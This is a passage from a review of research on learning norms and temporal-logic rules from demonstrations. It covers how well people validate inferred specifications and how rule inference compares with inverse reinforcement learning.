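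In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. The table shows the learner's recall and precision. Recall is the share of the practised norms that it learned with at least 95% confidence, and precision is the share of its learned norms that the other agents held.

| Norms practised | Recall after 75 steps | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps |
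|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Learning was fast compared with earlier methods that need millions of steps, but most of what the agent learned was false, and precision fell as it watched for longer. Some of the extra norms were harmless because they followed from real ones. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the agent concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaners kept cleaning it.

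The learner also made the opposite mistake, underestimating a norm that did exist. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but this meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the norm and gave it an average probability of only 0.4.

If enough agents mistakenly believe that a norm exists, it can become real. In another experiment, three learning agents started with no norms, tried out possible ones and watched each other. They converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Each agent treated the others' compliance as evidence that a norm existed.

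### Habit, convenience and obligation

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested norm inference on an agent that had no norms to infer. They gave each cell of a 4×4 grid a random reward and recorded an agent that maximised its reward. In 50 trials, the learner still produced norms, and an agent that followed them often earned almost as much reward as the original agent.

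The researchers see this as a strength. They appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict it. They argue that assuming a norm can likewise be useful even if the agent has none. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict or copy behaviour, but it does not help a robot decide whether to object when someone does things differently, or whether to take a long detour to keep a rule that nobody cares about.

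The two learners rule out some other explanations for behaviour that looks like a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz compare behaviour with that of a random agent. If nobody crosses a river because there is no bridge, the random agent doesn't cross it either, so their score gives "never cross the river" no credit. But a random agent rarely takes the shortest path, so a rule that describes a convenient route can score well. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare behaviour with self-interest, which rules out convenience as an explanation if the learner knows what people want. Neither comparison rules out habit. If someone always hangs their coat on the left of two identical hooks, a norm against using the right one explains this better than chance or self-interest does. Watching more people helps only if their habits differ.

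Sanctions are better evidence of a norm than regular behaviour, because people seldom rebuke others for breaking a mere habit. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) presents a learner that uses sanctions along with observations of agents moving through a network of places. It compares each of a small set of LTL rules, such as "never visit this place" or "after this place, go directly to that one", with the hypothesis that there is no norm. The method assumes that the agents' possible plans are already known. Some punishments express only a personal dislike, so the model gives these a small probability at every step.

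Suppose that people rebuke half of all violations of a real norm, and that they also issue rebukes out of personal annoyance after 1% of steps, whatever anyone does. If an act broke a norm, a rebuke is then about 50 times as likely as it would otherwise be, and the absence of one is about half as likely. A single rebuke therefore outweighs five occasions without one.

Earlier methods for learning norms relied either on sanctions, which are rare when people comply, or on what people consistently do and avoid, which is misleading when people often break the norms. Cranefield and colleagues combined the two. When violations were few, their agent behaved acceptably at least 70% of the time with many norms and up to 99% with few. Visible sanctions substantially increased the share of norms it found. But a norm that everyone always follows never produces a sanction, so it can be indistinguishable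 from a shared habit.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, partly because designers can often make machines want to comply. They agree that sanctions are also evidence that a norm exists, and say their framework could include them. None of these learners uses apologies, which could help where sanctions are missing. A farmer who fails to catch the cleaner and apologises shows that the obligation exists and that they accept it. People also apologise for pure accidents, so a learner would have to allow for that, just as Cranefield and colleagues allow for personal dislikes.

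Demonstrations can leave gaps in what a learner infers about a norm, even when every demonstrator complies with it. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a learner that watches law-abiding drivers at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. The drivers never enter the crossing on green while someone is on it, and the situation never arises in the data. A classifier trained only on these drivers learned that green means go, so it never flagged a car that entered on green while someone was crossing. The paper's own model represents obligation directly, treating something as obligatory if it is true after every permitted move. It also requires at least one permitted move in every situation, because everything would count as obligatory in a situation with none. With one additional rule written by an expert, the model learned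 which moves were permitted in every situation, including about 81 situations that never occurred in the data.

People and models trained on human text can often fill such gaps from general knowledge of traffic. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for learning norms, removes this advantage by using arbitrary norms of invented communities. The learner has to infer them from behaviour and apply them in new situations.

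A learner that correctly identifies an obligation may still have learned a bad one, since communities can enforce cruel norms as firmly as kind ones. Olson, at Northwestern University, argues that systems which learn norms only from evidence have to "get lucky" with ethical examples, and proposes building in some basic moral norms as guard rails. The safety formula that Watanabe and colleagues ask users to supply could serve as such a guard rail if someone knows which norms to specify.

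## Whether people can check an inferred rule

Every symbol in a formula has a defined meaning, so a person can read the formula and approve it before a robot acts on it. This seems to be a safeguard that a neural network does not offer. Camacho and McIlraith use the word "interpretable" in their paper's title, as do Kasenberg and Scheutz.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and looked for evidence behind the 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Three cited relevant research on people, but none built the findings into its algorithm. None had anyone other than the authors try to interpret the results.

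Software can check whether a robot's plan satisfies a formula, but only people can decide whether the formula captures what they want, a step engineers call validation. To do this, they need to know what the formula permits, not just what its symbols mean.

### Thirty judgements about capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested validation on 62 adults, recruited mostly from a pool of volunteers from the general public but also from formal methods groups. They counted 13 as familiar with formal methods, after lowering the self-ratings of people whose explanations showed they had misunderstood the term.

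After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting position on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
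- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Suppose a specification requires blue to stay away from the red agents and reach the flag within 20 steps. Many plans that satisfy it win, but the specification is still invalid because blue could satisfy it without winning, by reaching the flag and then staying there.

Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, decision trees, or structured text, which used English words in place of symbols and indentation to show which parts belonged together. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

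The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification significantly affected accuracy, although participants made slightly more mistakes on complex ones. They tended to prefer the text but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods did better, but the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28.

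### The bias towards approval

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, it is easy to picture blue taking the flag home. This shows that the specification permits a win, but a valid specification must permit only wins.

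A person with this bias will tend to overlook missing requirements, as in "F bowl" when the plate has to come first. The more often they approve wrong formulas, the weaker their approval is as evidence that a formula is correct. Suppose a learner's formula is correct 80% of the time, and a person approves 90% of correct formulas and 60% of wrong ones. An approved formula is then correct with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12), or 86%, only slightly above the original 80%. If the person approved only 10% of wrong formulas, the probability would be 97%.

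Asking people how sure they are would not help much. Participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), in which students and researchers who knew LTL judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. These people were more accurate. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every set of answers except one, which was about traces that violated the formula. This exception fits the bias, but it is much weaker evidence than the capture-the-flag results.

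### Making people draw examples

The same group (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*) then tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. (In machine learning, the same term means that a machine chooses its own questions.) They gave 55 people ten specifications each. Blue now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The only answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would score 50%.

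A control group answered without drawing anything. Two other groups had to draw runs on the grid, either three winning runs that satisfied the specification before answering "valid" or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
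|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs, no feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time the task took. The results exclude eight people who gave up on the task, so they may make the method look better than it is. They also do not show an improvement over the earlier 45%, because that experiment had three possible answers.

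In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs that participants drew broke the specification the runs were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who correctly rejected it were less likely than people who wrongly approved it to have drawn a run that satisfied it. Some participants therefore gave the right answer for a bad reason, rejecting the specification because of a losing run that it did not allow. The exercise for "valid" is also flawed, because three winning runs do not show that every permitted run wins.

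The approval bias did not clearly recur, as a specification's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. However, each participant made a third as many judgements, on longer formulas, and two of the three groups had to draw more to approve a specification than to reject it. That extra work could have offset the bias. Confidence again did not indicate accuracy, as it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

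One participant found a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get itself tagged, this person checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Searching for failures is the right approach because a single example settles the question only if it is a failure. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

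They also suggest that a computer could show people runs that satisfy the formula with robustness just above zero. These runs would help reveal a badly placed threshold, such as a safety distance that is too short, but they may not reveal a missing requirement. For example, an agent that takes the flag and never brings it home can satisfy the incomplete specification by a wide margin.

### How far the game resembles checking one's own rule

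In both experiments, participants had to predict what a given specification would allow on a given map and whether each permitted run would win. They did not compare the specification with an intention of their own, as someone who has just shown a robot how to set the table would. Checking is easier for that person in some ways, because they know the task well and may recognise, without predicting anything, that they never meant "fork before spoon". It is harder in other ways, because they may not have decided what they want in every situation.

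The game also could not test whether people notice unnecessary requirements, because a specification that forbids some harmless plans still counts as valid if every remaining plan wins. The experiments therefore do not show how often people would catch the extra clauses that the Bayesian learner added to its formulas. The air combat study does not show this either, because its mission commander judged exercises rather than formulas.

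Siu and colleagues do not treat their figures, including the 45% and the 65% average in the second experiment, as estimates of how people would perform with real robots, and readers should not either. Their more general conclusion, that exact symbol meanings do not by themselves make a formula easy to validate, is better supported, since people did no better when they read the symbols in English. The finding that confidence is a poor guide is also better supported, because it appeared in both experiments. The approval bias is less certain, with a large effect in one experiment and no clear effect in the other. It is still a good reason not to count a person's approval as a safeguard until someone has measured how often people approve wrong formulas.

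### Reading more into a formula than it states

People have difficulty checking an inferred rule partly because they misread individual formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 answers from students and researchers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three of the groups. The groups did not all get the same questions, so the percentages are best compared between tasks within a group.

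| Task | Researchers at an LTLf symposium | Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 8% | 2% | 27% |
| Describe a formula in English | 20% | 16% | 48% |
| Write a formula from English | 34% | 21% | 66% |

Greenman and colleagues regard describing a formula as similar to reading a specification and deciding whether it is correct. Even the researchers made more than twice as many mistakes describing formulas as judging traces. This supports learning methods in which people label traces instead of reading formulas, like the one in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*.

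People who misunderstand a temporal logic formula often take it to be stronger than it is. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a free online tutor. Its roughly 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The most common misconception, behind 29% of the wrong answers, was assuming an extra "always". For example, people read G (x → y) as G (x → G y), which requires y to stay true once x has occurred. Another 24% of the wrong answers involved other ways of taking a formula to be stronger than it is.

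Someone who reads a formula this way could approve a rule that is too loose, believing it already includes the missing requirement. However, the percentages are only a rough guide, because the tutor builds its wrong options from misconceptions the researchers already knew about.

Specialists make mistakes as well. Prasad and colleagues illustrate the second kind of error with someone who expects F x to behave like (not x) U x, but the two formulas are equivalent. If x is ever true, there is a first step at which it is true, and x is false at every step before that.

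In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people formalised rules more correctly with ready-made patterns than with LTL. But the participants were writing rules, and patterns may help less when people have to work out everything a finished rule permits.

### Checking an English version

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, hide the formula from the person checking it. Their system uses a language model to translate an English requirement into STL, then translates the formula back into English. The person either accepts this version or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the system tries again, for up to ten rounds.

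In one example, a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The language model wrote F instead of G, and the English version of the formula read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The mistake is much easier to see in the English than in the formula, where one letter is wrong.

This is compatible with the finding that text made no difference in capture the flag, because participants there had to work out the consequences of a specification for every possible plan. Here, people only have to compare a sentence with what they meant, which is closer to how someone would check an inferred rule. But they have already put their requirement into words. Someone who has only given demonstrations may not have, and would have to notice for themselves if the English version left something out.

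The quality of the English translation also matters. The online tutor translates unusual formulas piece by piece and turns F (n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are confusing.

Ye and Yin tested their system with people in 280 sessions, covering 40 requirements and seven language models. People accepted a formula in 202 sessions (72%), including 154 of the 160 sessions with the four strongest models. These figures measure how often people were satisfied, not how often the formula was correct. Experts checked 634 formulas that an automated judge had accepted and confirmed 629 of them. They did not audit people's decisions, so the results do not show whether people are biased towards approval when they read English.

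In a separate test of how such a bias could affect results, Ye and Yin gave the automated judge a 10% chance of accepting each wrong formula. With a weaker language model, the share of accepted formulas rose to 92%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76% to 62.5%. With the strongest model, the share of correct formulas fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. The drop is larger for weaker models because they propose more wrong formulas, and each one is another chance for a false approval. If a model proposes five wrong formulas in a row, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

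### Checking what the rule produces

People can also judge behaviour that the rule generates. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, 35 people looked at eight arrangements of coloured objects in and around a box. The arrangements followed 12 undisclosed spatial rules. Participants then made eight arrangements of their own, following any patterns they had noticed. Afterwards, they described these patterns in English and, after an introduction to a formal language for spatial relations, wrote them as a formula.

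A program inferred another formula from each person's arrangements. Averaged over the 12 rules, 92% of the inferred formulas included a given rule, compared with 61% of the English descriptions and 28% of the participants' own formulas. The researchers note that matching the English to the rules is partly subjective.

The program then generated one new arrangement from the inferred formula and one from the participant's own formula. Participants tended to agree that the first matched the patterns in their demonstrations and to disagree that the second did. So they could see that something was wrong with the result of a formula they had just written. The researchers always showed the arrangement from the inferred formula on the left, so a preference for one side could have affected the comparison, but probably not enough to explain such a clear result.

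A single good arrangement is weak evidence that a rule is right, because a rule that is too loose can produce one by luck. The rules in this study were also spatial rather than temporal, so a person could see an arrangement at a glance instead of having to watch a run from beginning to end.

Some people can use temporal formulas to explore an agent's behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* describes ASQ-IT, a system that lets people query an agent's behaviour in a restricted form of LTLf. In a 2025 user study of ASQ-IT, participants with no training in logic were good at writing and interpreting these queries. Some misunderstood the constraints that a query placed on the agent's trace, most often by ignoring them. Overlooking a constraint in a query produces the wrong examples, and the same mistake may lead someone checking a specification to approve the wrong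 rule.

Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they cannot simply answer yes. They also propose showing example runs next to each specification. A learner that already keeps a list of candidate formulas could do both, using runs that some candidates accept and others reject. Neither experiment on capture the flag tested this.

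## Inferring a rule compared with inferring a reward

People often approve wrong formulas, so readability alone is a weak reason to infer a rule instead of a reward. Stronger reasons concern how a robot acts on what it has learned, especially in a new environment.

### A reward that leads through lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate the problem on a version of their coloured grid without the water and drying tiles, where the robot only has to reach a charger and avoid lava. They used maximum entropy IRL, which fits a reward that makes the demonstrated paths likely, with as few other assumptions as possible. The reward could depend on three features: whether the robot was on lava, whether it was on a charger and whether it was wet.

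A robot with such a reward maximises a discounted total, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.69, the best path avoided the lava and reached a charger. When the charging tile in the top left corner was removed, the best path under the same reward and γ ran through lava, although a safe path to another charger existed.

Suppose, for example, that a robot earns 1 point for reaching a charger and loses 0.3 points for stepping on lava. One charger is four safe steps away. Another can be reached in four steps through lava, which the robot touches at step 2, or in ten steps by a safe detour.

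| Route | Total with γ = 0.69 | Total with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Near charger, safe path | 0.227 | 0.961 |
| Far charger, through lava | 0.084 | 0.667 |
| Far charger, safe detour | 0.024 | 0.904 |

While the near charger exists, the robot goes there with either value of γ. Once the near charger is gone, the robot with γ = 0.69 crosses the lava, because six extra steps make the remaining charger worth so much less. On the original map, any lava penalty above zero makes the safe path the best one, so the learner can't infer how large the penalty should be from knowing that this path was the best.

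Raising γ to 0.99 would solve the problem here. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that someone would have to supervise such adjustments, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. The formula "F yellow and G not red" needs no adjustment, because any path that touches lava violates it, however much time the path saves.

This is one example on one map, and it compares a learned reward with a written formula. In the researchers' experiment, the robot already had the rule about lava and inferred only the rule about drying off. A learner can also get the lava rule wrong, as Watanabe and colleagues' automaton learner did when it merged too many states.

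A correctly learned rule carries over to new surroundings. Watanabe and colleagues generated 1,000 traces of an underwater robot that had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, preferably in that order. Their learner recovered the structure of the task exactly. They then moved the fish into the robot's path to the wreck, and the robot visited the fish first, an order that was less preferred but still correct.

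### Tasks that need a memory

An ordinary reward depends only on the present state and action, so it cannot express "dry off before recharging" unless the state records whether the robot is wet. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives a minimal example with three states. It is like a robot that must alternate between two rooms, A and B, passing through a hallway each time.

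For any ordinary reward, there is a best policy that always takes the same action in the hallway. A robot that always turns towards B, however, alternates correctly at most once, because after that it always enters the hallway from B. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate at 50%, but that is the rate for a robot choosing at random, and a robot with a fixed choice fails more often. In temporal logic, the alternation rule is G (A → X X B) and G (B → X X A).

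The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that the reward is still unknown during IRL, so there is no way to tell which parts of the history matter. Recording all of it makes the number of states grow exponentially. As Arnold and colleagues note, the robot then also never visits the same state twice, so it has nothing to generalise from.

A reward machine is a finite automaton that produces a reward with each transition, so its rewards can depend on past events and still take any value. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour alone. They assume, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do for their norm learner, that the demonstrator favours actions with a higher long-term value. Their method randomly changes parts of a candidate machine and tends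 to keep the changes that explain the demonstrations better.

On a version of the wet-robot task, a robot trained on the inferred machine earned the same average reward as the demonstrator. However, the learner used 1,000 demonstrations of 25 steps each, whereas Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used five. The learner also had to be given the number of states in the machine and the possible rewards. But it searched millions of machines, while the formula learner had only 930 candidates.

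Memory is therefore an argument against ordinary rewards, but not against rewards in general.

### Combining tasks

If a robot has learned two rules separately, it can join them with "and", and any run that satisfies the combined rule satisfies both. Rewards are harder to combine. If delivering a parcel earns 10 points and touching lava loses 1, a robot that maximizes the sum will cross lava to deliver the parcel. Its behaviour depends on the scales of the two rewards, which nobody chose with the combination in mind.

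More careful methods of combining rewards exist for "do both" and "do either". According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, these methods only limit how far the robot falls short of optimising both rewards, so it may still enter the lava.

Joining rules with "and" helps only if the robot can satisfy them together. If lava surrounds the only charger, no run satisfies "F yellow and G not red" (eventually reach the charger and never touch lava), whereas a reward still ranks the options. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their norms numerical weights to handle such conflicts.

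### Shoplifting and other lessons

Stuart Russell and others suggested that IRL could align machines with human values. In response, Arnold and colleagues raised the problem of memory and also objected that a learner adopts whatever values it observes.

Their example is a shopper with $50 who wants a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to them. Getting caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Buying the trinket gains 30, while stealing it gains 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught. If p is below 30%, a shopper who maximises this reward steals, and an IRL learner that watches the shopper will learn to steal too.

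A system that learns formulas would do no better with the same evidence. Arnold and colleagues accept that the problem affects all moral learning by observation, but argue that a learned reward is harder to correct, for instance through conversation. With a formula, someone can add the requirement that the robot never leave the shop with unpaid goods.

They also argue that ethical behaviour involves intentions, reasons, norms and what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand look different, but both can follow the norm of attending to someone in pain. An IRL system may learn what to do without learning why. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to formulas, since "G not red" does not explain what is wrong with red tiles.

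They also object that agents should not have to try forbidden acts, such as stabbing someone, to learn that those acts are wrong. This objection applies more to learning by trial and error than to IRL, which learns from watching others.

### Goals that come in degrees

A reward can express trade-offs because it sets an exchange rate between outcomes, the same feature that sent the robot through lava. A person may want a robot to walk for an extra minute to avoid a puddle, but not for an extra hour. A true-or-false rule needs a cut-off somewhere between the two, and it treats all detours on the same side of the cut-off alike.

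Topper and colleagues tested a graded goal in a grid with two coffee machines. Bringing weak coffee to the office earned 1 point and bringing strong coffee earned 2. The formula "F coffee" treats the two as equal, while "F strong" treats weak coffee as a failure. The robot averaged 2.0 points after learning from a demonstrator who averaged 1.37. It did better because the researchers made the demonstrator's choices noisy, while the robot fully optimised the reward it inferred.

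A common objection to rules is that a goal like "run as fast as possible" cannot be written as a true-or-false condition. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that their specifications cannot express every reward, but reply that such goals often follow from a true-or-false task, such as winning a race. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of finishing at each step. A runner who needs 10 steps wins with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and one who needs 12 wins with probability of about 54%. A runner therefore maximises the chance of winning by running as fast as possible.

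The reply works for races because the risk of losing grows with every step. A lone jogger who wants to go faster has no rival, and inventing one to produce the right behaviour amounts to designing a reward. The strong coffee example raises the same difficulty.

Rewards are also easier to search for. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a small change to a weight makes the demonstrations slightly more or less likely, so the learner can tell which way to adjust it. This works for many weights at once, and researchers have used neural networks as reward functions. These networks can take continuous measurements as input, so nobody has to define a proposition such as "too close to the person". Formulas change in discrete steps, such as replacing G with F, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues list the lack of gradients among the main difficulties of learning rules.

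These advantages are smaller for rewards with memory. Topper and colleagues' reward machines depend on hand-made labels, as formulas do, and their learner also searches by random jumps. Rule learners have also become faster. Watanabe and colleagues learned an automaton from the five wet-robot demonstrations in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the original search through formulas.

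### Behaviour that fits too many goals

Successful demonstrations always fit the formula "true", which accepts every trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that a reward of zero in every state likewise explains any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Inferring a formula and inferring a reward by IRL therefore both require assumptions beyond the demonstrations.

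*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how much behaviour can reveal about a reward machine. Suppose that in the hallway, the robot turns towards B 90% of the time after visiting A but only 10% of the time after visiting B. The robot's position is the same in both cases, so the two histories must have left the machine in different states. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and uses a satisfiability solver to find the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different states.

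Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers the machine up to an equivalence class, the set of all machines that would produce the same behaviour in that environment. The learner needs an upper limit on the machine's size and the agent's exact action probabilities after every history up to some finite length. Real demonstrations provide only estimates of these probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

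Two machines in the same class can still lead to different behaviour on another map. Similarly, the robot's reward in the lava example fitted the behaviour on the first map but failed on the second. A formula that fits every demonstration can fail in the same way if it is the wrong one.

### Rewards computed from formulas

Some methods combine the two approaches by calculating a reward from STL formulas. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, start with demonstrations and a set of formulas that the user has written, such as "always avoid obstacles", "eventually reach the goal" and "get there quickly". The method then

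1. measures each demonstration's robustness on every formula and adds up the results, giving more weight to formulas that others depend on;
2. spreads a good demonstration's score over its states in rising amounts, so that a score of 2 over four states becomes 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2;
3. gives a negative score to the offending states of a demonstration that breaks a strict requirement, and zero to its other states;
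4. adds up the rewards from all the demonstrations, with better ones counting for more.

A robot then learns to maximise the total by trial and error. The table compares how many demonstrations this method and maximum causal entropy IRL each used.

| Task | IRL | STL-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7×7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 150 | 4 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 800 | 5 |
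| Mountain car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

The IRL method learned only from optimal demonstrations, while the STL-based method also learned from bad ones. But the STL-based method started with more information, because its formulas already specified where to go and what to avoid. The IRL method had to infer this from the paths. The table therefore shows how many demonstrations a written rule can replace, but not that rules are easier to infer than rewards.

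The same caution applies to Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, who extended the method to simulated robot arms. The robot now improves on the demonstrations by adding its own best runs to them and recalculating the reward. To balance several formulas, it maximises

sum of robustness values − λ × sum of the differences between each pair.

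Suppose one run has robustness values of 3, 0 and 1 on three formulas, and another has 2, 1 and 1. Both sums are 4, but the pairwise differences add up to 6 for the first run and 2 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the runs score 1 and 3, so the robot chooses the second, more balanced run.

With five demonstrations per task, the robot reached a target in more than 99% of trials, placed a cube in 96% and opened a door in 100%. It also learned to push the cube when the target was on the table, an acceptable shortcut. Puranic and colleagues list between 16 and 100 demonstrations for the IRL baselines. However, only the new method had the formulas, again, and the baseline figures for the reaching tasks come from other researchers' papers. One IRL method also managed the cube and door tasks with between 4 and 16 demonstrations, though its learning on the door task was unstable with only four.

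### Comparing inferred formulas with inferred rewards

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) makes a more relevant comparison because its method infers the formula. The method takes the task's reward as given and looks for the rule that the demonstrators obeyed while pursuing that reward. A genetic algorithm first finds a formula that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many of the robot's earlier runs as possible. The robot then learns to earn as much reward as it can while satisfying that formula, and the next search uses its new runs.

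Two of the four tasks involved visiting or avoiding coloured regions, one involved wiping a surface with enough pressure, and one involved sliding a peg into a shallow hole. ILCL broke the true rule less often than all five baselines on every task, both in the training environments and in new ones. In the new environments, every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for the IRL method Hier-AIRL, which did better at wiping, although its robot often got stuck at the starting point.

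ILCL broke the peg rule in 63.3% of runs in new environments, although usually by a small margin. Many of these violations probably occurred because the robot didn't follow the formula it had learned. Cho and colleagues found that 11.2% of the runs that satisfied one of the inferred peg formulas broke the true rule. The figure was 18.5% for one of the formulas about visiting regions in order.

All the methods received the same features for the rule, and the IRL methods also received features related to the reward. But ILCL was given the reward, while the IRL methods also had to learn it. The other three baselines learned numerical constraints that apply to each state and action separately, so they could not represent an order of visits. Their poor results are evidence that memory helps, but a reward machine would also provide memory.

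A fair test would give a formula learner and a reward-machine learner the same demonstrations, propositions and prior knowledge, then move both robots to a new map. Topper and colleagues came closest by using the wet-robot task, but they did not run the formula learner of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. That learner compares every pair of candidate formulas to build a graph of implications, which they estimated would take weeks or months with millions of candidates.
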